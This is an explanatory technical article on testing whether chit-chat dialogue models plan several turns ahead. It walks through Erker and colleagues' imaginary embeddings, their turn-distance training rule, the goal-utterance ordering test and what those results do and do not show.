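# Multi-turn planning in chit-chat dialogue models and the goal-utterance ordering test

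## What would it mean for a chit-chat model to plan several turns ahead?

A chit-chat model, also called an open-domain dialogue model, holds open-ended conversations with no fixed task, such as a chat about the weekend or a film. A turn is what one speaker says before the other speaks. To plan several turns ahead, the model would have to take into account where the conversation will be later when choosing its reply. It is hard to tell from reading their conversations whether chit-chat models do this or only answer the last message, so researchers have built tests for it.

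Erker, Schaffer and Spanakis (2022), in *Imagination is All You Need!*, proposed two tests. Both use a real, completed dialogue, and the system sees only the opening turns, called the history. In the ordering test, it must put three utterances from later in the dialogue into their true order. In the reply-ranking test, it must pick the real next reply from many machine-written ones by judging which is closest to a known later utterance. A goal utterance is a later utterance that represents the point the conversation should reach. Erker and colleagues call the tests long-term and short-term planning evaluation, respectively, and how to interpret the results depends on what "planning" means in those names.

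### Talk with and without a task

Planning is easiest to define in task-oriented dialogue. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) defines task-oriented systems as those that solve specific problems in one domain, such as booking a cinema ticket or a restaurant table. In *Microsoft Dialogue Challenge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) released dialogues of this kind along with simulated users, each with an explicit goal. One simulated user's goal is to get two tickets for *Deadpool* at nine tomorrow evening, at a particular cinema in Seattle. A plan here is a sensible sequence of questions that collects the details the system lacks. At the end, the software marks the conversation a success only if it produced a booking for a film that meets the user's constraints.

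Chit-chat has no form to fill in and no success flag. If two people drift from the weather to a cousin's wedding, no record shows whether either of them meant to get there. Small talk can still have a purpose. *More than Chit-Chat* (2024), on robots for small talk, describes an early agent by Bickmore and Cassell that used small talk to build trust and comfort alongside its practical task. The designers gave that agent its purpose, however. The harder case is a model that learned to chat from text without being given one.

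### Why training leaves the question open

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position *i* in a training text, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and its loss ℓ*ᵢ* is large if it gave the true next token a low probability. Training reduces the sum ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ*ₙ*. No term in that sum represents where a conversation should be three turns later, and this is also true of the loss for a model that learns to predict the next whole utterance.

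The training objective alone doesn't determine whether such a model plans ahead or only reacts. Later positions reuse what the model computed at earlier ones, so an adjustment that lowers the loss at a late position can change the computation at an early one. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two possible results. The model may compute something that is useless for the present token because it will help later, which they call pre-caching. Or the features that serve the present token may also happen to serve later ones, which they call breadcrumbs. They found clear pre-caching on an artificial task that required advance preparation, little in the small language model GPT-2, and somewhat more in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also reports a short planning horizon on some tasks and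 a longer one on tasks that require it.

Later stages of training don't settle the question either. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dai et al., 2025) reports that many open-source models learned to follow instructions over several turns implicitly, from data that mixed single-turn and multi-turn conversations. Developers also commonly tune models on human preferences between replies, but *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley et al., 2025) points out that this mostly rewards the immediate reply. A conversation can be poor even if every reply earns a high reward. In the paper's example, a user wants an engaging article, and the model drafts a decent introduction and then a decent list of conclusions, but the two don't fit together.

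Their remedy was to score a reply by the average quality of the whole conversation across simulated continuations. On a document-editing task, a judge model's ratings of interactivity rose from 46 to 92 out of 100, while prompting the original model to be proactive raised them only to 62. An objective that covers later turns can evidently change what a model does at the current one. But these were writing, coding and mathematics tasks in which the user had a goal. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues that existing methods for rewarding individual turns rely on restrictive, task-specific assumptions. Chit-chat has no task on which to base such assumptions.

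### The same conversation, produced two ways

A reactive system picks a reply only for its fit to the history. A steering system also favors replies that make a given later goal more likely. If *h* is the history, *r* a candidate reply and *g* the goal, a reactive system looks for the *r* with the highest P(*r* | *h*). A steering system also gives weight to P(*g* later | *h*, *r*), the chance that the conversation reaches *g* if the system says *r* now.

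A transcript may show little of this, as an invented example illustrates. A user writes that they spent the whole weekend painting the kitchen. The system has three candidate replies: a question about the colour, a remark that they must be worn out and could use some time off, and a joke about living on takeaways. Suppose these fit the conversation so far with scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A reactive system chooses the remark about time off because it fits best. The user answers that they have two weeks in August and nothing booked. The best-fitting reply is now to ask where they would like to go. They say Norway, and the conversation turns to fjords.

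Suppose a second system has the goal of steering the conversation to foreign travel. It estimates the chance that each candidate leads there within a few turns, say 0.02 for the colour, 0.4 for the time off and 0.05 for the takeaways. It also picks the remark about time off, then asks where the person would like to go, and the person mentions Norway. The two transcripts match word for word, although only the second system chose its remarks to reach that topic.

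If the goal changes to cooking, the takeaway joke becomes a better choice for the steering system. The reactive system doesn't use a goal to choose its reply, so it talks about time off again.

*Target-Guided Open-Domain Conversation Planning* (Kishinami, Akama and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example in which a model had to steer a conversation to the word "landscape". The conversation opens with how-are-yous, moves through nursing, a grocery store job and the wish to become a dental hygienist, then turns to hobbies, photography and finally landscapes. A reader who didn't know the target would take it for ordinary small talk. The evidence of steering comes from a comparison across 1,000 pairs of opening line and target word. The chat model Blender reached the target 2.4% of the time with no strategy, and 42.5% of the time when it followed a chain of intermediate words chosen beforehand.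 The model wrote both sides of these conversations, so it didn't have to deal with an unpredictable partner.

### Four claims and the evidence each needs

"The model plans several turns ahead" can stand for any of four claims:

1. Human conversations are predictable several turns ahead.
2. A scoring model has learned this predictability.
3. A chat model can steer to a goal that someone gives it.
4. A chat model forms plans unprompted.

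A conversation's plannability is how far its later course can be predicted from its earlier turns. It is a property of the conversation and doesn't depend on the model used. To show that a conversation is plannable, a predictor has to do better than chance on later turns, and ideally people would take the same test. An utterance like "oh, okay" could appear almost anywhere, so no person or model can place it without other clues. Erker and colleagues had no human benchmark. They acknowledge that cutting every dialogue at fixed positions mixes the plannability of the data with the quality of their scoring method, so a low score has at least two possible causes.

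A high score on unseen dialogues is more informative, since it means the scorer found some regularity in them. That regularity may not come from planning, because conversational routines also create order. For example, greetings come early whoever is talking. Showing that a scorer detects more than these routines requires controls that remove such simple cues.

Neither claim is yet about a chat model choosing what to say. In the reply-ranking test on everyday dialogues, the chat model DialoGPT writes 100 candidate replies from the dialogue history alone. A separate model then ranks these and the real reply by closeness to the goal utterance. A good result reflects the ranking model's ability and leaves open whether DialoGPT could steer the conversation toward the goal by itself.

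To test this, the chat model has to write its own replies while a partner responds, and the experimenter has to compare how often the conversation reaches the goal when the model is given the goal and when it isn't. Reaching the goal is too weak a criterion on its own. Kishinami and colleagues point out that an agent whose target word is "computer" could answer a question about sports by declaring its love of computers, so they also had people rate how smooth each conversation was and how likely it was to occur in real life.

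Unprompted planning is the hardest claim to establish, because there is no supplied goal against which to check the conversation. The evidence has to come from inside the model. It must show that the model represents some later point in the conversation, and that changing this representation changes the replies leading up to it. Success at steering toward supplied goals isn't enough, because a model could reach any goal it is given without planning toward one when none is given.

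### Is small talk goal-directed anyway?

Erker and colleagues look for planning in chit-chat because they think even chit-chat is always goal-oriented. Dialogue models learn to produce likely text and tend to be dull, whereas people often don't say the most likely thing. Erker and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people talk with goals. They quote the psychologist Rauni Myllyniemi, who wrote in 1986 that "conversation is a goal-directed process", and cite Dunbar, Marriott and Duncan (1997) for the view that people change topic to suit their audience and use conversation to shape social relations. They also cite psychological work on inner speech, which describes people simulating dialogue in their heads before they speak.

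In *Conversation As Planned Behavior*, Hobbs and Evans (1980) adopted the working hypothesis that speakers use planning mechanisms much like those of artificial intelligence. They analysed one free-flowing conversation through the participants' goals, plans and beliefs, and found order in talk that looked incoherent. Their analysis shows that the hypothesis is workable, but not that the speakers had those plans, since an analyst with a finished transcript can often find a goal that would make sense of it.

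In the study by Dunbar and his co-authors, observers listened to 45 casual conversations in public places and noted the topic every 30 seconds. Social matters took up about two-thirds of the time. Szala, Wacewicz and colleagues (2025), including Dunbar, revisited the question in *How much conversation content is actually social*, using a corpus of informal Polish conversations, and put the share at about 85%. Both studies measured what people talk about, and Szala and colleagues say explicitly that they did not focus on how topics develop or follow one another. Neither study shows that people plan several turns ahead. People may well talk in order to bond, but they can do that one friendly reply at a time, with no idea where the conversation will be in four turns.

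Even if people plan their small talk, it would not follow that models do. A model trained on human transcripts learns the patterns that people's goals leave in the text. It might reproduce those patterns by representing goals of its own or by predicting each reply from the ones before it, and knowing that people plan wouldn't show which. The tests also don't use information about anyone's intentions. In preliminary work, Erker and colleagues fixed a late utterance in a dialogue and found that earlier utterances grew more similar to it as the dialogue approached it. They describe this property as useful for guidance whether or not the speaker intended to reach that utterance. The case for plannability could therefore rest on the test scores alone, without any claim about intention.

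### The two corpora

Those scores come from two collections of dialogues. One is *DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017), which contains 13,118 dialogues from websites where learners of English practise everyday conversation. The largest topics are relationships (33%), ordinary life (28%) and work (14%). After Erker and colleagues merged consecutive utterances by the same speaker, the dialogues averaged 7.84 turns. DailyDialog is the chit-chat corpus of the two, though it also includes service talk in shops and restaurants. Its dialogues tend to keep to one topic and finish within a reasonable number of turns, whereas transcripts in the older Switchboard corpus often run past 150 turns and cover three or more topics. Practice dialogues may well be easier to predict than spontaneous talk.

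The Microsoft Dialogue Challenge corpus provides the task-oriented contrast, with 2,890 dialogues about cinema tickets, 4,103 about restaurant reservations and 3,094 about taxis. Its dialogues average 6.51 turns, so a goal three or four turns away is about half a conversation ahead. An utterance in DailyDialog averages 14.6 tokens, so evidence that a model prepares for its next few tokens doesn't show that it plans to the end of its current reply, let alone several turns ahead.

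### Embeddings, similarity and ranks

Erker and colleagues' scoring method turns each utterance into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Training arranges the arrows so that utterances with a relevant relation, such as similar meaning, point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how far two arrows **a** and **b** agree in direction:

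cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the arrows (1, 0) and (1, 1), it is about 0.71.

The experimenter sorts the candidates by similarity score and finds the rank of the true answer. Hits@K is the share of test items in which the true answer is among the K highest-ranked candidates. Average rank is the mean position of the true answer, with 1 as the best possible. If the true answer comes 1st, 3rd, 8th and 40th on four items, Hits@5 is 50% and the average rank is 13. That average is mostly due to the one item ranked 40th, so it helps to have both figures. Either figure means little without the chance level. With one real reply among 100 generated ones, random ranking gives a Hits@5 of about 5% and an average rank of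 51.

Cosine similarity is awkward for a test of order because it is symmetric. The similarity of **a** to **b** equals that of **b** to **a**, so comparing two plain embeddings can show that a question and its answer belong together, but not which came first.

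## How can an embedding learn how far apart two utterances are in a conversation?

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so Erker and colleagues give each utterance two embeddings, one for when it comes earlier in a pair and one for when it comes later. They train these embeddings so that similarity falls as the number of turns between two utterances grows. They call the method curved contrastive learning, by analogy with the curvature of space-time, and the vectors imaginary embeddings. Contrastive learning is training that moves some pairs of vectors closer together and others further apart.

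The method grew out of a preliminary finding that utterances grow more similar to a fixed later utterance as the conversation approaches it. This finding used ordinary sentence embeddings, which reflect only meaning, and the rise was uneven. Utterances from the person who will say the later one are usually more similar to it than the other person's, so similarity goes up and down on alternate turns. One likely reason is that speakers keep to their own concerns and wording. Ordinary embeddings therefore already contain some information about turn distance and who is speaking, but none about direction.

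### Two embeddings for each utterance

In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) had already built a network for comparing the meanings of sentences. The network is a bi-encoder, which encodes each sentence separately and scores the pair by the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It uses the same encoder for both sentences because similarity of meaning is symmetric, as *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) points out.

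The order of two utterances matters, so Erker and colleagues attach a special token, either BEFORE or AFTER, to each utterance before encoding it. The same network encodes both versions, but the token changes its output. B(*x*) is the vector for utterance *x* with the BEFORE token, and A(*x*) is its vector with the AFTER token. The score for "*x* comes shortly before *y*" is cos(B(*x*), A(*y*)), and the score for the opposite order is cos(B(*y*), A(*x*)). The two scores can differ because they compare different pairs of vectors.

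Take the question "Where would you like to go?" and the answer "Norway", with invented two-dimensional vectors. If the question's BEFORE vector is (1, 0) and the answer's AFTER vector is (0.8, 0.6), their similarity is 0.8. If the answer's BEFORE vector is (0, 1) and the question's AFTER vector is (1, 0), their similarity is 0. The first score is evidence that the answer soon follows the question, while the second gives no evidence for the reverse order.

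### The training rule

Training slides a window along each dialogue. Let *u*₀ be the first utterance in the window, *uᵢ* the utterance *i* turns later, and *l* the length of the window. The target for the pair is:

target for cos(B(*u*₀), A(*uᵢ*)) = (*l* − *i*) / *l*

Erker and colleagues set *l* to 5. Applied to the invented conversation about painting the kitchen, with one unrelated utterance added, the rule gives these targets:

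| Utterance with BEFORE | Utterance with AFTER | Relation | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| I spent the whole weekend painting the kitchen. | You must be worn out. You could use some time off. | 1 turn later | 0.8 |
| I spent the whole weekend painting the kitchen. | I have two weeks in August and nothing booked. | 2 turns later | 0.6 |
| I spent the whole weekend painting the kitchen. | Where would you like to go? | 3 turns later | 0.4 |
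| I spent the whole weekend painting the kitchen. | Norway. | 4 turns later | 0.2 |
| I spent the whole weekend painting the kitchen. | The fjords must be lovely. | 5 turns later | 0 |
| Where would you like to go? | I spent the whole weekend painting the kitchen. | reversed | 0 |
| I spent the whole weekend painting the kitchen. | The 9.40 leaves from platform six. | random | 0 |

Random utterances also appear on the BEFORE side, again with a target of 0. For each pair, the loss is the squared difference between the network's similarity score and the target. If the network gives 0.7 to a pair three turns apart, whose target is 0.4, the loss is (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

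Sentence Transformers' *Semantic Textual Similarity*, a guide to the software library for such models, describes the same kind of loss for sentence pairs with a similarity score, such as 0.8 or 0.3. Curved contrastive learning takes the scores from the utterances' positions in the transcript, so nobody has to annotate the pairs.

Sloped targets worked better than flat ones. When Erker and colleagues trained versions with flat targets of 1 and 0, the best of these ranked true next utterances 4.3% worse than the best imaginary embeddings.

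However, the rule only distinguishes short distances. An utterance five turns ahead gets the same target as one from an unrelated conversation, and pairs further apart never enter training as pairs from one dialogue. *Triple-Encoders* (Erker, Mai and colleagues, 2024) restates the rule with sloping targets only for distances of one to four turns. Either way, training provides no signal for telling five turns from eight, or either from a random pair. If the embeddings carry any information about longer distances, it has to come from generalisation, for example because utterances from one conversation share a topic.

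### Why a score is not a turn count

After training, the average similarity falls as the distance between utterances grows, and it stays fairly low for reversed pairs. But Erker and colleagues report that the averages are far from the targets, so a similarity of 0.4 can't be read as "three turns away".

Squared error probably explains part of the gap. When the network can't distinguish between training pairs that have different targets, the score that minimises the loss is the average of those targets. Suppose "oh, okay" directly follows a certain kind of remark in half of the relevant pairs, with a target of 0.8, and is a random utterance in the other half, with a target of 0. The best score is then 0.4, which is also the target for a pair that is reliably three turns apart. So the similarity score reflects both how far away an utterance is and how likely it is to belong in the conversation.

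The formula also gives a target of 0 to 16 of the 20 pairs from each window. The average target is only 0.1, so a network should give low scores to pairs whose targets it can't predict well.

In later measurements of the same method, Erker, Mai and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.22 between the utterances of a history and the true next utterance, compared with 0.07 for random utterances. Older utterances in a history have lower targets, so even a perfect fit would average 0.5 over four utterances, not 0.8. For ranking, the absolute values don't matter much, provided that the true utterance scores higher than the other candidates.

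### What the zero pairs can teach

A network can reject many random pairs of utterances by topic alone, without learning anything about time. For example, a remark about kitchens and a remark about train platforms are unlikely to come from the same conversation.

In *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in puzzles. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a maze whose walls differ between games but stay fixed within each game. The usual training method treats two positions from the same game as a matching pair and positions from different games as non-matching. The network could tell these pairs apart almost perfectly by their walls, so its embeddings clustered by maze instead of reflecting progress through the game. The researchers fixed this by also including non-matching pairs from the same game, which have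 identical walls. With this change, the method outperformed existing ones on four of five puzzles.

A model could learn to match utterances by topic instead of learning how far apart they are, especially on DailyDialog, where most conversations stay on a single topic. Curved contrastive learning is less prone to this than the usual method because it compares pairs from within a single dialogue. Some of these pairs are reversed, and topic can't show which of two utterances came first. Others have different target scores, which fall as the utterances get further apart.

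A network could learn to score many reversed pairs low from other simple cues alone. Li and colleagues report that DailyDialog follows common two-turn patterns, such as a question followed by information, or a request followed by a commitment. The network needs more than these patterns to fit the difference between 0.8 and 0.2, but we can't tell from the loss alone how much more it learned.

### Speaker tokens

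In the training dialogues, the two speakers strictly alternate, so an utterance an odd number of turns ahead belongs to the other speaker and one an even number ahead belongs to the same speaker. A second version of the embeddings uses this by adding another token to the BEFORE utterance, O for odd distances and E for even ones. Each utterance then has two BEFORE vectors, one for comparison with what the partner says later and one for comparison with what the same person says later. The targets remain 0.8 and 0.4 for the odd distances and 0.6 and 0.2 for the even ones.

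This addresses the uneven rise in similarity that prompted the method, because the network no longer has to fit both speakers with one vector. The paper's main text mentions extra training pairs with the wrong speaker token and a target of 0, but the formula in the appendix doesn't include them. If the formula is complete, training never directly penalised a high score under the wrong token.

Using the speaker tokens also requires knowing whether the later utterance is an odd or an even number of turns away, which the plain version does not. This is harmless when the candidate is always the next utterance, but in other tests it reveals something about the answer.

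### Keeping the meaning

The network learns turn distance alongside natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The two standard datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, contain 570,000 and 430,000 labelled sentence pairs. The network encodes the two sentences in a pair as vectors **u** and **v**, and a small classifier uses **u**, **v** and the difference |**u** − **v**| to assign probabilities to the three labels.

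Erker and colleagues wanted the embeddings to capture similarity in meaning as well as turn distance, so that similar utterances would get similar vectors even if their exact wording never occurred in training. Earlier results suggest that training on language inference helps with this. Reimers and Gurevych compared embeddings with human ratings of sentence similarity on seven datasets. Averaging the outputs of BERT, a widely used pre-trained text encoder, gave a mean rank correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.75 after training on language inference.

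The researchers started from BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with a modified pre-training procedure, and trained them on both objectives for five passes through DailyDialog's 11,118 training dialogues. For the booking corpus, they added a second stage of training on 9,088 booking dialogues, using only the turn-distance objective.

### Encoding each utterance once

A bi-encoder is cheap because it can store its vectors and reuse them. The alternative is a cross-encoder, which processes both texts together and has to run again for every pair. Reimers and Gurevych work through the case of finding the two most similar sentences among 10,000. There are 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs, which took BERT about 65 hours on one graphics processor. Encoding the 10,000 sentences separately took about five seconds, and the comparisons took a fraction of a second more. That makes it about 47,000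 times faster. (Erker and colleagues give the figure as 234,000, which is the number of seconds in 65 hours.)

Imaginary embeddings save computation at every turn of a conversation because only the new utterance has to be encoded. ConveRT, an older model for selecting replies, compresses the whole history into one vector, so it has to process the earlier utterances again whenever a new one arrives. On the DailyDialog test dialogues, with histories of up to ten utterances, Erker and colleagues count 26,733 utterance encodings for ConveRT and 6,219 for their own method, a factor of 4.3. A system could also add up the scores for the older turns while the other person is still speaking.

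Encoding utterances separately reduces accuracy. A bi-encoder has to fit everything relevant about each utterance into a vector without using the other utterance, while a cross-encoder can compare the two texts word by word. When Reimers and Gurevych tested both designs on the similarity of arguments about unfamiliar topics, the correlation with human ratings was 0.57 for the cross-encoder and 0.51 for the bi-encoder.

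### Choosing the next utterance

To judge whether a candidate *c* could come next, Erker and colleagues compare it with every utterance in the history *h* and add up the results:

score(*c* | *h*) = Σ cos(B(*uᵢ*), A(*c*)), summed over all *uᵢ* in *h*

Suppose the history is the first three utterances of the kitchen conversation and the network had learned its targets exactly. "Where would you like to go?" is three, two and one turns from those utterances, so it scores 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.8. The remark about fjords belongs to the same conversation but would come too early as the next turn. It is five, four and three turns away, so it scores 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The remark about the train on platform six scores 0.

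The experiment ranked each true utterance against all the utterances at the same position in other test dialogues. On DailyDialog, the version with speaker tokens and the full history placed the true utterance in the top 10% on average at every history length, compared with 50% for random ranking. For histories longer than two turns, it beat DialogRPT, a model for ranking replies, by at least 2.8% and ConveRT by 0.5%. The lead over ConveRT is small, and the embeddings were trained on other DailyDialog dialogues, while DialogRPT and ConveRT were ready-made models.

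An utterance ranked in the top 10% can still be far from the top of the list, because there can be hundreds of candidates. In the 2024 experiments, the same method with a newer encoder gave the true utterance an average rank of 31. A scorer could also do well by recognising the topic, since every other candidate came from another conversation. Taking those candidates from the same position stops a scorer from relying on which utterances usually open or close a conversation, but the task still doesn't require it to distinguish the next turn from the one after it.

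Results on the booking corpus were weak, and using only the last utterance was almost always better than summing over the whole history. This is probably because booking dialogues are so similar that the right question for one customer would suit many others.

The sum is also a crude way to combine a history, because each utterance contributes independently of the others. If one person says "My flight leaves at six" and later adds "The car won't start," an offer to call a taxi follows naturally from the two together, but much less clearly from either alone. Erker, Mai and colleagues identify this missing context as the method's core limitation, and their triple-encoders address it by combining utterances in pairs.

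### A scorer that writes nothing

The network learns from transcripts of human-written dialogue, without a chat model. It outputs a vector, so it can't produce a reply. The released version with speaker tokens has 125 million parameters and runs on its own. A user enters a history and some candidate utterances as text and gets back scores. Its Hugging Face page, *Imaginary Embeddings SpeakerTokens*, now marks the model as deprecated because its embeddings are low quality, and recommends triple-encoders instead.

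When such a scorer ranks a chat model's candidate replies by closeness to a goal, as in the reply-ranking test, the chat model's parameters don't change, so any planning toward the goal comes from the ranking.

A system can use the scorer to pick the candidate nearest the goal at each turn, so Erker and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to generate a complete path. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) instead treats a conversation as a path through an embedding space, trains a model to predict the next step, and searches through simulated continuations to estimate the value of each possible reply. Its predictions were better for the language model's turns than for the human's, because people's responses varied more.

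## How does the goal-utterance ordering test work, and what did it find?

In the ordering test, a scorer gets three shuffled utterances from later in a real dialogue and has to restore their original order. Erker and colleagues used their imaginary embeddings as the scorer. The test doesn't involve a chat model, so the results are evidence only about how predictable conversations are and what a scoring model has learned.

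### Building a test item

The experimenter sets the length of the history, the spacing between the three goal utterances, and the gap between the history and the first goal. If the history is the first two utterances of the dialogue, the spacing is two turns and there is no gap, the goals are the third, fifth and seventh utterances. With a gap of one turn, the goals are the fourth, sixth and eighth. The spacing is always at least two turns, so no goal directly follows another.

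The invented conversation about the kitchen can serve as an example if it runs for one more turn. The history is the remark about painting the kitchen and the reply about time off. The goals are:

- A: I have two weeks in August and nothing booked.
- B: Norway.
- C: I've wanted to see them since I was at school.

The same person says all three goals, as in every setting that Erker and colleagues report, because speakers alternate and the goals were always two or four turns apart. The scorer therefore can't use a change of speaker to tell the goals apart. It also isn't given what the other person says in between, which here includes the question that "Norway" answers and the mention of fjords that "them" refers to.

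Three goals have six possible orders. ABC is the true order and CBA is its reverse. The other four (ACB, BAC, BCA and CAB) are partly correct, since each has at least one pair of goals in the right order. Erker and colleagues rank the true order against these four and compare it with the reverse separately.

### Three scorers

The simplest scorer adds up the similarities between neighbouring goals. Let *s*(*x*, *y*) be cos(B(*x*), A(*y*)), the score for "*x* comes shortly before *y*". The chain score of an order is:

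chain(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *s*(*x*, *y*) + *s*(*y*, *z*)

Suppose the network gives these invented similarities: A–B 0.6, B–C 0.5, A–C 0.3, B–A 0.1, C–B 0.1 and C–A 0.05. The six orders then score as follows:

| Order | Chain score | Pairs the right way round |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 3 of 3 |
| CAB | 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65 | 1 of 3 |
| BCA | 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 | 1 of 3 |
| ACB | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 2 of 3 |
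| BAC | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | 2 of 3 |
| CBA | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0 of 3 |

The scorer ranks ABC first, which is correct. CAB ranks second, even though it puts the last goal first, because it keeps the strong link from A to B and the chain scores only adjacent goals. The top two orders are therefore not necessarily similar, so if the true order ranks second, the one ranked first may be badly wrong.

The second scorer adds the history. It gives each goal *x* a history score *h*(*x*), the same sum that ranks candidates for the next utterance, and rewards orders that start close to the history and end far from it:

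score(*x*, *y*, *z*) = chain(*x*, *y*, *z*) + *h*(*x*) − ½*h*(*y*) − *h*(*z*)

If the history scores are 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C, then ABC gets 1.1 + 0.9 − 0.25 − 0.2 = 1.55, and CAB gets 0.65 + 0.2 − 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.1. Including the history scores here widens ABC's lead from 0.45 to 1.65.

The third scorer, greedy choice, leaves out the chain and picks the goal with the highest *h*(*x*) as the next one. It only has to find the first of the three goals. It needs less computation than scoring every possible order, because the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of goals. Ten goals have 3,628,800 orders, but greedy choice needs only ten history scores to pick the first. Erker and colleagues usually weighted every history utterance equally, but they also tried giving older ones less weight.

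### Chance levels

Random ranking puts the true order first among the five 20% of the time and above its reverse 50% of the time. A random pick of the next goal is right 33.3% of the time.

The 20% chance level is too low for a scorer that relies on topic similarity. If similarity were symmetric, so that *s*(A, B) equalled *s*(B, A), ABC would always tie with CBA, but CBA isn't one of the five orders. ABC would therefore rank first whenever A and C were the least similar pair, which would happen a third of the time with arbitrary similarities. Imaginary embeddings aren't symmetric, but a shared topic probably raises their similarity in both directions, so their real chance level may lie between 20% and 33.3%.

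A symmetric scorer would do even better if topics drifted gradually, because each goal would resemble its neighbour more than the goal two places away. It could do well against the four partly correct orders without any information about which utterance came first, so only the comparison with the reverse order isolates direction.

### The main results

Erker and colleagues averaged their main results over three settings. All had a history of two utterances and a spacing of two turns, with a gap of zero, one or two turns before the first goal. Without speaker tokens, the scores were:

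| Scorer and comparison | Chance | DailyDialog | Booking corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: true order first of five | 20% | 49.99% | 58.72% |
| Chain: true order above reverse | 50% | 79.17% | 85.28% |
| Chain plus history: true order first of five | 20% | 50.69% | 61.59% |
| Chain plus history: true order above reverse | 50% | 78.54% | 86.25% |
| Greedy choice: correct next goal | 33.3% | 57.87% | 66.30% |

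All of these scores are well above chance, and the first-of-five scores are well above the stricter 33.3%. In the comparison with the reverse order, the chain was right about four times in five on DailyDialog, so the embeddings carry information about direction. This is good evidence that the scorer learned some regularity in how everyday conversations unfold.

The figures don't show how often the scorer would choose the true order from all six, because the true order would have to beat both the four partly correct orders and the reverse. On DailyDialog it failed to beat the reverse 20.83% of the time, so the chain's full success rate must lie between 29.16% and 49.99%, compared with 16.7% by chance. The exact rate depends on how much the two kinds of failure overlap.

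Scores were higher on the booking corpus, which Erker and colleagues attribute to the fixed structure of task-oriented dialogue. If most customers choose a film before they choose seats, a scorer can learn that order. The similarity between bookings probably made it hard to pick out the next utterance among utterances from other bookings, but it isn't a problem in this test because all the candidates come from the same dialogue.

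Speaker tokens made little difference on DailyDialog, where the chain's score rose from 49.99% to 51.60%. On the booking corpus, the tokens lowered the chain's score slightly, to 56.83%, and the score for greedy choice dropped from 66.30% to 56.05%.

### The average rank of 1.87

The correct order had an average rank of 1.87 in the ordering test. Erker and colleagues describe this as its rank among the six possible orders, but the Hits figures show that the rank is out of five.

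With five candidates, the average rank follows from the Hits@K scores. The true order starts at rank 1 and drops one place for each K from 1 to 4 at which it falls outside the top K. This gives:

average rank = 5 − (Hits@1 + Hits@2 + Hits@3 + Hits@4)

For the chain on DailyDialog without speaker tokens, the four scores are 49.99%, 70.62%, 85.26% and 93.42%. The formula gives 5 − 2.993 = 2.007, which matches the 2.01 in the main results table. That table contains eight such averages, covering two scorers, two embedding versions and two corpora. The relevant chance level for their mean of 1.87 is therefore 3, not 3.5.

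An appendix table reports ablations, which are experiments that remove part of a method to see how much it matters. It also repeats the main results for comparison, but with ranks out of six. Including the reverse order pushes the true order down one more place whenever the reverse scores higher, which happens in 20.83% of cases for the DailyDialog chain. Adding 0.208 to that chain's average rank of 2.007 gives 2.215, close to the table's 2.21. The table's eight figures for the main results average 2.04, against a chance level of 3.5.

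The slip doesn't change the overall result much. A rank of 1.87 out of five is about 57% of the way from chance to a perfect score, and 2.04 out of six is about 58%. Reading 1.87 as a rank out of six would give 65%. The combined figure also makes chit-chat look slightly easier than it was because it includes the booking corpus. The average on DailyDialog alone is 1.97 out of five.

### How much does the history help?

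The chain reached 49.99% on DailyDialog by comparing the three goals with one another, without using the history. The score therefore shows that the scorer can often identify which of two utterances came first when given both, neither of which a planner would have at the start of the conversation. It can't show that the opening of a conversation predicts its later course.

If the opening turns said much about the order of later ones, adding them should have raised the score clearly. On DailyDialog it rose only from 49.99% to 50.69%, and accuracy against the reverse order fell slightly. The history made little difference at any of the three gaps:

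| Gap before the first goal | Dialogues | Chain | Chain plus history | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 385 | 57.66% | 57.92% | 70.13% |
| 1 turn | 323 | 46.13% | 46.75% | 56.97% |
| 2 turns | 230 | 46.52% | 47.39% | 46.52% |

Greedy choice uses only the history, so it is the scorer most relevant to plannability. Its accuracy fell from 70.13% when the first goal was the next utterance to 46.52% when the goal was two turns later. Chance accuracy is 33.3% throughout.

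Part of this fall could come from the change of dialogues, because only the longer ones have room for a gap. But a comparison within the same dialogues shows that distance itself matters. In one setting, the history is the first two utterances and the goals start after a gap of two turns. In the other, the history is the first four utterances and the goals start immediately. Both settings use 230 dialogues, and the chain has exactly the same scores in both, so the goals must be the same. Adding the two utterances just before the first goal raised the accuracy of greedy choice from 46.52% to 62.61%, and the score of the chain plus history from 47.39% to 50.87%.

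This is to be expected from the training rule. If the network had learned its targets exactly, the three goals would have history scores of 1.4, 0.6 and 0 with two history utterances and no gap. A gap of two turns would reduce the scores to 0.6, 0 and 0, and a gap of three would reduce them to 0.2, 0 and 0. Erker, Mai and colleagues later found that the latest utterance in a history contributed most to recognising the next one. With the original embeddings, much of the information was already lost one utterance further back.

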